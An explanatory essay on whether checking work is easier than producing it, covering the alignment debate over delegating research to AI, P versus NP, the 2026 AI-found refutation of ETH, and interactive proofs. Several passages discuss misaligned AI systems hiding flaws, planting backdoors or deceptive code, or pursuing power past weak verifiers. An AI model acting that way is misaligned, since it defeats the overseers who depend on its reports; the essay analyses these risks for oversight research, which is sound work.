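# Is checking easier than producing? The dispute over verification and generation in open-ended work

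## What is the claim that checking is easier than producing?

Any piece of delegated work has two parts. Generation means producing a candidate answer, such as a proof, program, paper, plan or design. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a candidate is correct or good enough. Either part can take far more effort than the other. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, while anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box holds the digits one to nine. Someone can invent a new diet in an afternoon, but finding out whether it makes people healthier may take a trial with hundreds of volunteers over several years, and the result may still be ambiguous.

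Many plans for using artificial intelligence depend on useful work being easier to check than to produce, like the sudoku and unlike the diet. If it is, people can let machines produce the work and spend their own time judging it. The usual slogan is "verification is easier than generation", sometimes with "evaluation" instead of "verification". Hardly anyone doubts this for sudokus, but people dispute it for research, strategy and design.

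The generator is the person or system that produces the work, and the verifier is the person, program or system that accepts or rejects it. A finished sudoku contains everything a verifier needs, but other answers are quick to check only when they come with extra information, called the witness. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the consultant John D. Cook (2024) gives the standard example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second once somebody supplies them. The primes are the witness. The diet has no witness, because nothing its inventor could supply would remove the need for a trial.

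Designing a diet is also an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable answers and no complete written test of what counts as a good one. On such tasks, verifiers can mistakenly pass a bad candidate (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates that a verifier passes. Claims about how easy checking is mean little without these error rates, since a verifier who approves everything does no work and has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

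### Where the slogan came from

Computer scientists have long studied the gap between finding and checking solutions to well-defined problems. In the debate about AI safety, the claim that checking is easier than producing is most closely associated with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano replied in 2022 that this ran against experience in almost every field of research and development. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell a piece of software is useful to them without being able to write it. He said such cases turn up everywhere people want to hand work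 to others.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, made the same idea part of a research strategy. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) gave it as one of five reasons for optimism and supported it with examples from formal problems, sport, consumer products, hiring and academic research. He also gave exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted dog picture. He granted that his examples did not imply that the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they pointed strongly that way. The AI researcher Jason Wei has since called this idea the "asymmetry of verification". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he expects AI to become much smarter at tasks that people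 can verify than at other tasks.

### What Leike wanted it for

In an essay that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* dates to March 2022, Leike suggested building a "minimal viable product" for alignment rather than trying to solve it once and for all. Software companies use the phrase for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here it means an AI system good enough at alignment research to make faster progress than people make alone. The system would generate most of the research, and people would concentrate on evaluating it.

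Leike saw several advantages in aiming this low. The system need not be fully aligned, because people would distrust its output anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. It need not report every flaw it can identify in a proposal, provided people have another way to find them. It can do without long-term goals, persistent memory or an internet connection. But Leike also thought the research needs closer scrutiny than other AI output, because it would presumably shape how developers build the next generation of systems and so give a misaligned system a way to gain power.

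The slogan also supports recursive reward modelling, the training method Leike had in mind. People judge a system's answers with the help of AI assistants, and their judgements are used to train the system. If judging is easier than producing, an assisted person keeps an advantage over a generator of similar ability, and developers can repeat the process on harder tasks. Leike did not expect this to work without limit, but it had to work far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding all the bugs in one, but if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

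As a fallback, he argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked, and every AI developer would have to find one alone. This is a stronger argument against the view that evaluation is hopeless than against the view that it is slow. Scientists do convince one another, but often over years, with the help of replications, failures and a sense of which colleagues have been right before. A new AI system that produces thousands of proposals would not have that history.

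OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023. According to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since treated the difficulty of evaluation as a possible barrier to automating alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he stresses that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others.

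The claim matters most when AI systems do AI research and then help judge their successors. If checking is easier than producing, a person or a weaker system can vet a stronger successor before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, a flaw that one generation misses or hides passes to the next, which then judges the one after it.

### Four claims under one slogan

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has disputed the slogan for years. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to a single belief, that verifying solutions is generally easy. He doubted it on the evidence of his own house, where he expects that almost any object, looked into closely, would turn out to be worse than it need be in ways he had never noticed. Earlier, Wentworth had made a point about the computer-science version: the problems that inspired the slogan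 are ones whose answers are easy to check by definition. The replies to the 2024 post ran long, and one reader complained that the claim was too vague to assess. At least four different claims are in play:

- Relative cost: checking a piece of work takes less effort than producing work of the same quality.
- Low cost: checking is cheap in absolute terms, cheap enough that a buyer or manager will actually do it.
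- Selection: given several proposals, a verifier can pick out a good one.
- Certification: a verifier can establish that a particular proposal has no serious flaw.

The claim can mean that checking takes less work than producing, that checking takes little work, that people can pick the best of several options, or that they can certify an option as sound. An office chair shows how these differ. One commenter pointed out that sitting in a chair and finding it comfortable is far easier than making one, which is true and supports the first version. Wentworth replied that his neck had often grown sore at a desk because the chair and screen held his head at an awkward angle. He adjusted without noticing, the pain came hours later, and he had to investigate to find the cause. Checking a chair therefore takes little work when the question is comfort in the first five minutes, but not when it is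 posture. Picking the best chair in a showroom works as long as the chairs differ in ways a customer can feel. If all five strain the neck, the customer goes home with the best of five bad chairs. Certifying a chair would mean ruling out every way it might do harm over ten years of use.

Checking can be easier than producing and still take too long to be practical. If a research project takes a year and checking it properly takes four months, checking takes a third as long but still far more time than any volunteer reviewer will give. Even when checking is easier, delegating a task may not save effort. Suppose doing a task yourself takes ten hours, checking someone else's attempt takes four, and getting attempts takes no effort. If one attempt in four is good, a verifier who never makes a mistake will check four attempts on average to find a good one, which takes sixteen hours, six more than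 doing the task yourself. In general, delegation saves time only when V/p is less than G, where G is the time needed to produce the work, V is the time needed to check one attempt, and p is the share of attempts that are good. This calculation is crude, since a verifier can often reject the worst attempts at a glance, but it shows why the quality of the generator matters even to someone who is excellent at checking.

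Certification is the most demanding of the four because it concerns every part of the work at once. No single observation can prove a program sound the way one real bug can prove it faulty. Leike acknowledged this difficulty in a caveat to his essay. If people fear that an AI system has hidden malicious code in a program, they cannot simply run the program to see what happens, and he allowed that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. So when the standard is certification, even the claim that checking takes less effort than producing can fail. He also described a way to plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. An evaluator who did not know this method would read the training code and pass it.

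A commenter on Wentworth's post made a useful distinction between two such cases. In the first, the reviewer cannot tell whether the work is right and can reject it or ask for a clearer version, so the worst outcome is a false rejection and some lost time. In the second, which is the dangerous one, the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The commenter thought this second case was rare with good reviewers, but that is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on who wrote the work and why.

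Whether checking is easier can also depend on the level of the question. Another commenter, describing a review of a colleague's code, said that checking a finished feature takes much less time than building it. Whether it was the right feature to build is hard to judge without knowing the whole project, though a few months of watching users may settle it. The commenter would rather judge the company's direction personally than check someone else's judgement of it.

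### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. The slogan is that checking is easier than producing, but Wentworth's post argued against the claim that checking is easy. Shah wrote that a refrigerator with faults its owner never noticed counts against the slogan only if making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. That seems right about refrigerators, since a buyer who cannot spot a poor compressor is not going to design a good one.

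Shah conceded that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves and that, as Wentworth suspected, their intuitions might come from a belief that checking is easy. But he denied that his support for delegation rests on that belief. He assumed that AI progress will go ahead regardless, without very sudden jumps, and that new problems will appear as systems grow more capable. At some point, people will have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and will need to align systems four times as smart. Shah argued that if the existing systems are misaligned, further research by humans alone was unlikely to change much anyway, and if they are aligned, using them surely improves the odds. The difficulty of checking still bears on whether to slow AI development, but on his account it matters little to whether to delegate.

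This argument is weak because people may not know which case they are in. Misaligned systems whose research looks sound could persuade their developers to go ahead when they would otherwise have stopped. Shah acknowledges this danger in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, where he compares AI-driven research to hiring. One risk he lists is a recruit whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and he says such risks are more severe with AI. His argument gets most of its force from assuming that progress will continue, so that stopping is not an option.

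Christiano did not reply to the 2024 post. One commenter said that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since joining the US government. Another doubted that he thinks verification is easy in general, since he considers it hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

Wentworth said his argument did not require most important properties to be hard to verify. He argued that one such property is enough to block outsourcing the alignment of an AI system if people must get that property right to survive. His candidates included strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations as ours does. This argument denies that people can certify everything they need to, but it is compatible with everything Shah said about how hard checking is relative to producing. They still disagree about how much of the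 work people want to delegate needs certifying. Some commenters thought a careful overseer could delegate mostly tasks that are easy to check and build systems that tolerate a few errors. Wentworth replied that some of the properties needed for survival are not easy to check.

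## What does P versus NP say about checking and finding?

The idea that checking is easier than producing has its most exact form in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The field's central open question, P versus NP, is roughly whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a number is prime. Computer scientists count a procedure as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of problems that some fast procedure answers correctly on every input. NP, which stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" and not "not polynomial", is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs,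 called witnesses, that a fast procedure can check. The definition requires no witness for a "no". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. Nobody knows whether NP contains any problems that are not in P.

### A formula with 50 variables

The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. It starts from a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause, such as "x1 is true, or x7 is false, or x20 is true", specifies values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

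Suppose a logical formula has 50 variables and 200 clauses of three variables each. Checking a proposed assignment of true and false values takes at most 200 tests, one per clause, and 600 lookups, which a person could do with a pencil in about an hour. Without a proposed assignment, exhaustive search faces 2^50 possibilities, or about 10^15, and a computer that tests a billion per second would need thirteen days to try them all. If the formula doubles to 100 variables and 400 clauses, checking takes at most 400 tests, while exhaustive search grows to about 10^30 assignments and 40 trillion years.

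Instead of trying every assignment, most practical 3-SAT solvers guess a few values, follow the consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, record a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. They solve a 50-variable formula almost instantly. But P versus NP concerns how the work grows on the hardest formulas as they get longer, and no known method keeps that growth polynomial. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, any problem in NP can be translated quickly into a 3-SAT formula, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

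### The number of right answers

Anyone with a perfect checker can find answers by guessing and checking until one passes. Let p be the share of guesses that are correct and T the average number of tries. The first try always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again, so T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. If guessing takes no time and each check takes time V, this method finds an answer in time V/p on average, so finding never has to take more than 1/p times as long as checking.

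The gap between checking an answer and finding one by random guessing is large only when correct answers are rare. If the 50-variable formula has a single satisfying assignment, finding it takes about 10^15 random guesses on average. But each clause rules out only one assignment in eight, so if the 200 clauses are random, about 2,800 satisfying assignments remain on average. Finding one of that many takes about 4 × 10^11 guesses, or under seven minutes at a billion guesses a second. With only 100 random clauses, roughly one assignment in 630,000 works, and finding one at that speed takes less than a millisecond on average.

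Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so this applies to them directly. If one in five of the product names a junior colleague suggests would do, a manager who always recognises a good name needs five suggestions on average, and finding is at most about five times as hard as judging. If the manager raises the standard, p falls and the gap widens again. p also depends on who is guessing, which is why the quality of the generator mattered in the previous section's delegation calculation. All this assumes that the checker never errs, which fails badly once somebody selects answers for their ability to pass.

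### What mathematicians know

P versus NP remains open, though most experts expect the two classes to differ. Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

The lack of progress is partly because standard methods of proof cannot settle the question. Researchers test a method by imagining that every computer can consult an oracle, a source of answers that it can query but not inspect. A theorem relativizes if it still holds with every oracle. As Gasarch recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so no method whose results all relativize can resolve whether P equals NP.

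In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch explains why he believes P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed, though he notes that this is not mathematical evidence. He finds it more compelling that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Three other conjectures he discussed were supported mostly by similar failed searches, and AI systems refuted all three in October 2026.

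One of them concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Checking a proposed triple takes two additions, while the standard search takes about n² steps for n numbers, or a trillion for a list of a million. Anthropic's algorithm lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about one per cent of the steps at a million numbers, before counting any overheads. Checking a triple takes far fewer steps than finding one even though 3SUM is in P, so the gap between checking and finding does not depend on P and NP being different.

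### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the closest of the three to the slogan about checking. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. As Fortnow restates it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. This was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would mean only that finding a solution takes more than polynomial time. Researchers used ETH to derive hardness results for many other problems.

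On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment and counts how many it has. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm counts satisfying assignments for clauses of any fixed length. Both algorithms run in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

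The notation o(n) in Anthropic's title stands for any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. Here the fraction shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant is one and logarithms are base 2, then at 65,536 variables log log n and √log n both equal 4, so the exponent is n and the algorithm saves nothing. At 2^100 variables the exponent is about 0.66n, and at 2^10,000 variables about 0.13n. The fraction eventually falls below any positive constant c that a defender of ETH picks, and that is enough to refute ETH.

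*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), by Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which attains the announced bound, does the same below 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula that fits in any computer's memory.

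Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that it starts to beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and lowered the estimate to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with improvements. He also proved that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can gain an advantage below about 2^6000 variables. A practical version would therefore need a different design, not just better constants. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning solvers used in practice.

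Both companies published proofs in Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI's Lean statement covers exact counting for formulas with clauses of fixed length, using polynomial memory, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the written paper has log log n. That bound is weaker than the paper's but still refutes ETH, and Szeider judged it a correct statement of the intended result. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem for a Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer that such proofs usually use. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the independent researcher Carlos Toledo has since added machine checks that extend both companies' results to a model of an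 ordinary computer.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in its file is the one people had in mind, a point Gasarch also makes. A mismatch between the two is a specification gap. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a person could read it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' statements. Software checks a proof that few people could follow, and a person reads a page or so of definitions, which is a good division of labour between strong and weak checkers. A Lean check does not explain why ETH fails. That has become easier to understand since Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a month after the announcements.

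Most of the original intuition survives. The new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. Even a running time of 2^√n, which would be much faster, comes to 2^1000 steps at a million variables, while n³ comes to about 2^60. Fortnow points out that the method gives nothing new for other famous NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, fall back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new running time is consistent with this, and many of the old hardness results survive with slightly smaller exponents. But the argument that supported ETH for 27 years, that a gap must be real because clever people have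 failed to close it, is now weaker.

### A selected sample

A proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether checking is easier than finding in work generally. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so comparing checking with finding across NP shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He suspects the same selection in daily life, since people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can judge.

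Producing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is easier than checking whether a given program halts. A program that prints "hello" and ends is enough for the first task, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do the second for every program. Suppose some program could always predict correctly whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a second program that gets the prediction about itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

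Several readers thought the comparison unfair, because the producer has to write only one program of their choice while the verifier has to handle every program anyone might write. A blank program, for example, is easy to verify. They are right that Turing's theorem rules out a universal method but doesn't rule out verifying most individual programs. But a verifier can't choose which program someone else submits. It might be one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. Knowing whether that program halts would mean knowing whether the axioms are consistent.

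Other readers offered cases that do not need an impossible problem. Anyone can multiply two primes to make a number called a semiprime, but a verifier who receives only a 2000-digit number has no practical way to tell whether it is a semiprime, because that would mean factoring it. This reverses the multiplication example from the previous section, making the number easy to supply and hard to check.

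A cryptographic hash function gives an even clearer example. It quickly turns any input into a string of, say, 256 bits, and nobody can practically reverse it. Suppose the task is to supply the hash of a prime number with at most 38 digits. The producer picks a prime and hashes it. The verifier sees only a string and has to hash primes until one matches. There are about 10^36 such primes, and trying them all at a billion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Without the limit on length, almost any string would be the hash of some enormous prime, and the verifier could approve everything.

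In the semiprime and hash cases, the producer starts from something that the verifier never sees. Multiplying and hashing are hard to reverse, so the result doesn't reveal how it was made. The same is often true of work done by people. A consultant who recommends closing a factory may have reached that view by walking around it for a month, but someone checking the recommendation doesn't have that experience.

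### Three replies

#### Supply a witness

One reader argued that Wentworth had misunderstood "verify" in complexity theory, where it means checking a proof of an answer, not the answer alone. The maker of a semiprime can supply its factors, and the maker of the hash can supply the prime, which makes both claims quick to check. A programmer can write a program without loops or recursive calls, which obviously halts, or supply a proof that a more complicated one does.

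Demanding a witness works when the producer has a short, explicit reason for the answer. In the semiprime and hash cases they must have one, because they built the answer out of it. But a producer can be right without such a reason, as when an experienced doctor feels that a patient is getting worse. Insisting on witnesses may be sensible, but anyone who does so concedes Wentworth's point, because they can then delegate only the class of tasks that he said the intuition came from.

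#### Send it back

A verifier can also refuse whatever is hard to judge. If a client asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a precise instrument. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a different program.

A strict verifier lowers p, the chance that an attempt is accepted. If half of a generator's programs halt, but only one in ten halts in an obvious way, a strict verifier waits for ten attempts on average instead of two. The extra attempts are often worthwhile, and engineers routinely make similar trade-offs. Many websites, for example, do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler formatting language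 that can do little harm. Strict verification fails when every adequate answer is too complicated to be obviously right, because the verifier then rejects every attempt.

It is also less safe against an author who wants to deceive. Wentworth answered that such an author looks for work that fools both the verifier and the person behind the verifier, so the dangerous program is the one that seems obviously fine. His critic replied that the program would no longer seem fine once someone else pointed out the trick, citing the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code and laypeople can quickly recognise the trick once shown it. Wentworth was not persuaded, because people who fail to notice undetectable tricks will think them rare however common they are. The critic reasonably answered that in software, someone who claims a vulnerability that others cannot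 follow can prove it by breaking into the system. Many domains, including research strategy, lack such a test.

#### Rerun the search

The most technical reply concerns a fixed yes-or-no question. Suppose some algorithm A finds a proof of "yes" whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A verifier then needs no proof, because it can run A on the question itself. Checking therefore never has to take more computation than finding when the question is fixed, which is also why P lies inside NP. The halting, semiprime and hash cases do not contradict this, because in those the producer chooses the question along with the answer. One reader attributed the confusion to the word "generate", which can mean finding a solution to a given problem or finding a problem that has a given solution.

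The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a verifier weaker than the generator, because rerunning the search requires everything the generator used, including its speed, knowledge and method. The 14 million tokens that Claude needed to find the 3-SAT algorithm come to roughly ten million words, which would take a person about 700 hours to read. Even a verifier with equal resources saves nothing, because rerunning the search takes as much work as the original search. The argument also depends on the answer being "yes" or "no". A newspaper editor who writes a second article on the same subject still has to judge the first. A weak verifier needs to use the generator's extra ability, either through a witness or by asking the generator questions, as in an interactive proof.

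### "Here is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

All three replies work best when the claim is that something exists, such as a satisfying assignment, a factor or a bug. The certification Wentworth asked for is a claim that something does not exist. Complexity theory has a separate class for such questions, coNP, in which "no" answers must have short witnesses but "yes" answers need not.

If the question about the formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses is "Is it impossible to satisfy?", one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" means that all of the roughly 10^15 assignments fail. Sometimes a short argument rules them all out. For example, if eight of the clauses involve the same three variables and each rules out a different combination of their values, those eight clauses prove that the formula can't be satisfied. But nobody knows a proof system that gives a short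 proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A proof that none exists would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. This is because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether any formula is satisfiable, and swapping its "yes" and "no" answers would decide whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

Software security is an everyday example of this asymmetry. One input that gets past a program's defenses proves there is a hole, but a proof that there is none must cover every possible input, and a program that reads just two 64-bit numbers has about 10^38 of them. Wentworth's critic was therefore right that a true claim of a vulnerability is easy to check in practice, but another reader could still ask how that helps. If an AI system points out a flaw, people fix it, and the system looks again, the program improves each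 time. The cycle ends when the system finds no more flaws, which is weaker evidence of security than a proof that none remain, and weaker still if the system has a reason to hide them.

Some flaws are harder to check for than a single bad input. One reader observed that asking whether a plan contains a secret message is like a coNP problem, while asking whether it is the first half of a strategy to seize power is closer to PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and researchers expect it to be larger than either. Its typical problems are about whether a player in a game has a move such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further move, and so on to a win. A winning strategy is not a short witness, because it needs a response to everything the opponent might do. If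 the opponent has ten options at each of ten turns, the strategy has ten billion lines of play, and a verifier given the whole strategy still has to read them.

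## How can a weak verifier check a stronger prover?

A winning strategy with ten billion lines of play is too long for a verifier to read, but the verifier can ask the prover questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea as the interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim. The verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins to choose its questions, and it accepts or rejects the claim after receiving the answers.

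A game with two balls shows why the verifier tosses coins. A colour-blind person cannot tell the balls apart, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, a friend who can see them will always answer correctly. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty right answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though they still cannot see the difference.

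An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can make the verifier accept any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can make the verifier accept a false claim except with some small probability, called the soundness error. In the ball game, the soundness error after twenty rounds is about one in a million. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, contrasts this with a traditional proof, a fixed text that a reader can check step by step without relying on chance. The soundness error limits the false acceptance rate for every false claim and every prover, so it is a much stronger guarantee than a rate measured on a batch of bad work.

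### The sum-check protocol

Much of the theory rests on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms while evaluating the function that produces them only once. Take the function g(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2, with arithmetic modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101). The prover claims to know the sum of g over the four inputs in which x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4. A verifier could add four numbers without help, but the steps are the same for 2^50 of them.

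1. The prover sends a formula in one variable, X, which should be the sum with x1 left open: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, adds the results and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in for X, which gives 28. If the formula was right, g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) must be 28. This is a smaller claim of the same kind, with one variable instead of two.
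3. The prover sends g(7, X) = 7 + 14X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 7 + 21 = 28, as it should.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and the new formula gives 77. It then works out g(7, 5) = 7 + 70 = 77 for itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and the verifier would reject. It needs another straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 1 + 3X. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet at X = 1. When the verifier picks 7, the false line gives 22 and the true one gives 28, so the prover must now defend the false claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 22. It has to send another false line, perhaps 7 + 8X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. The verifier picks 5, where this line gives 47, but computes g(7, 5) = 77 and rejects.

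*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) stresses that the protocol depends on that last step, the only time the verifier computes g. A lie in the first message forces a lie in the second, and the last lie is about a number the verifier can work out alone. The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one, because it can tell the truth from then on. It gets two chances of 1 in 101, so it escapes just under 2% of the time. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound: the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the number of values the arithmetic allows. A larger modulus therefore lowers the bound. With a prime near 2^61 in place of 101, the lying prover in this example would escape less than once in a billion billion attempts.

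The verifier must also check that each message is a straight line. Otherwise, with 101 possible values of X, a prover could send a complicated polynomial that equals 4X everywhere except at X = 1, where it equals 5. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5, and the verifier, testing it at a random number, would miss the discrepancy 100 times in 101.

Keeping the verifier's choice secret matters just as much. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 7, it could send 86 + 35X. The values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 121, which add up to 207, or 5 modulo 101. At 7 the value is 331, or 28 modulo 101, the same as for the honest polynomial. From there the prover could answer truthfully, and the verifier would accept a false sum. The weak verifier's advantage is that the prover has to commit to a polynomial before it learns which number the verifier will pick.

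### Proving that a formula has no solution

Sum-check applies to the hard case from the previous section, a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses that no assignment satisfies. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x1 is true, or x7 is false, or x20 is true" fails only when x1 = 0, x7 = 1 and x20 = 0, so the expression 1 − (1 − x1)·x7·(1 − x20) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The product of all 200 such expressions is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. Summing this product over all 2^50 assignments gives the number of solutions, so a sum of zero means the formula has none.

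The prover can now claim that the sum is zero and defend the claim in 50 rounds. Each variable appears in 12 clauses on average, so the messages are polynomials of degree about 12 instead of straight lines, and together they contain about 650 numbers. With a prime near 2^61, a false claim gets past the verifier less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. The verifier does a few thousand additions and multiplications, while the prover still has to work through about 10^15 assignments. A short exchange like this works for every unsatisfiable formula, although nobody knows how to write a short proof for each of them.

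The technique extends to a much wider range of problems. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the method for counting problems, and Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE, in papers published in 1992. PSPACE includes the question of whether a player in a game can always win. Shamir's proof turns "for every reply" into a product and "there is a move" into a similar arithmetic expression, with extra rounds to stop the degree of the polynomials from doubling at every turn. The verifier can check the answer without reading the winning strategy, through a conversation whose length grows polynomially with the description of the game.

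This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that a weak verifier can check a stronger prover. It covers certification, the most demanding version of the slogan, including claims that something does not exist, and it holds even against a prover with unlimited power that is trying to deceive. But an honest prover may have to do an exponential amount of work, which no real machine could do on a large problem.

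### Checking a computer that somebody else owns

For practical use, the honest prover must also be efficient. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes proofs for a client that pays a server to run a computation. The server runs in polynomial time, and the client checks the result in time nearly proportional to the length of the input. Computer scientists call these proofs doubly efficient.

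The client saves the most work when the computation splits into many steps that can run at the same time. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but these can all run at once, and about ten rounds of adding in pairs then produce the results. The client does roughly as much work as reading the two million input numbers and the million results, times modest factors. A written proof would not generally save as much. Lecture notes from MIT explain that nobody expects every computation of T steps to have a written proof much shorter than T, and interaction is one way around that limit.

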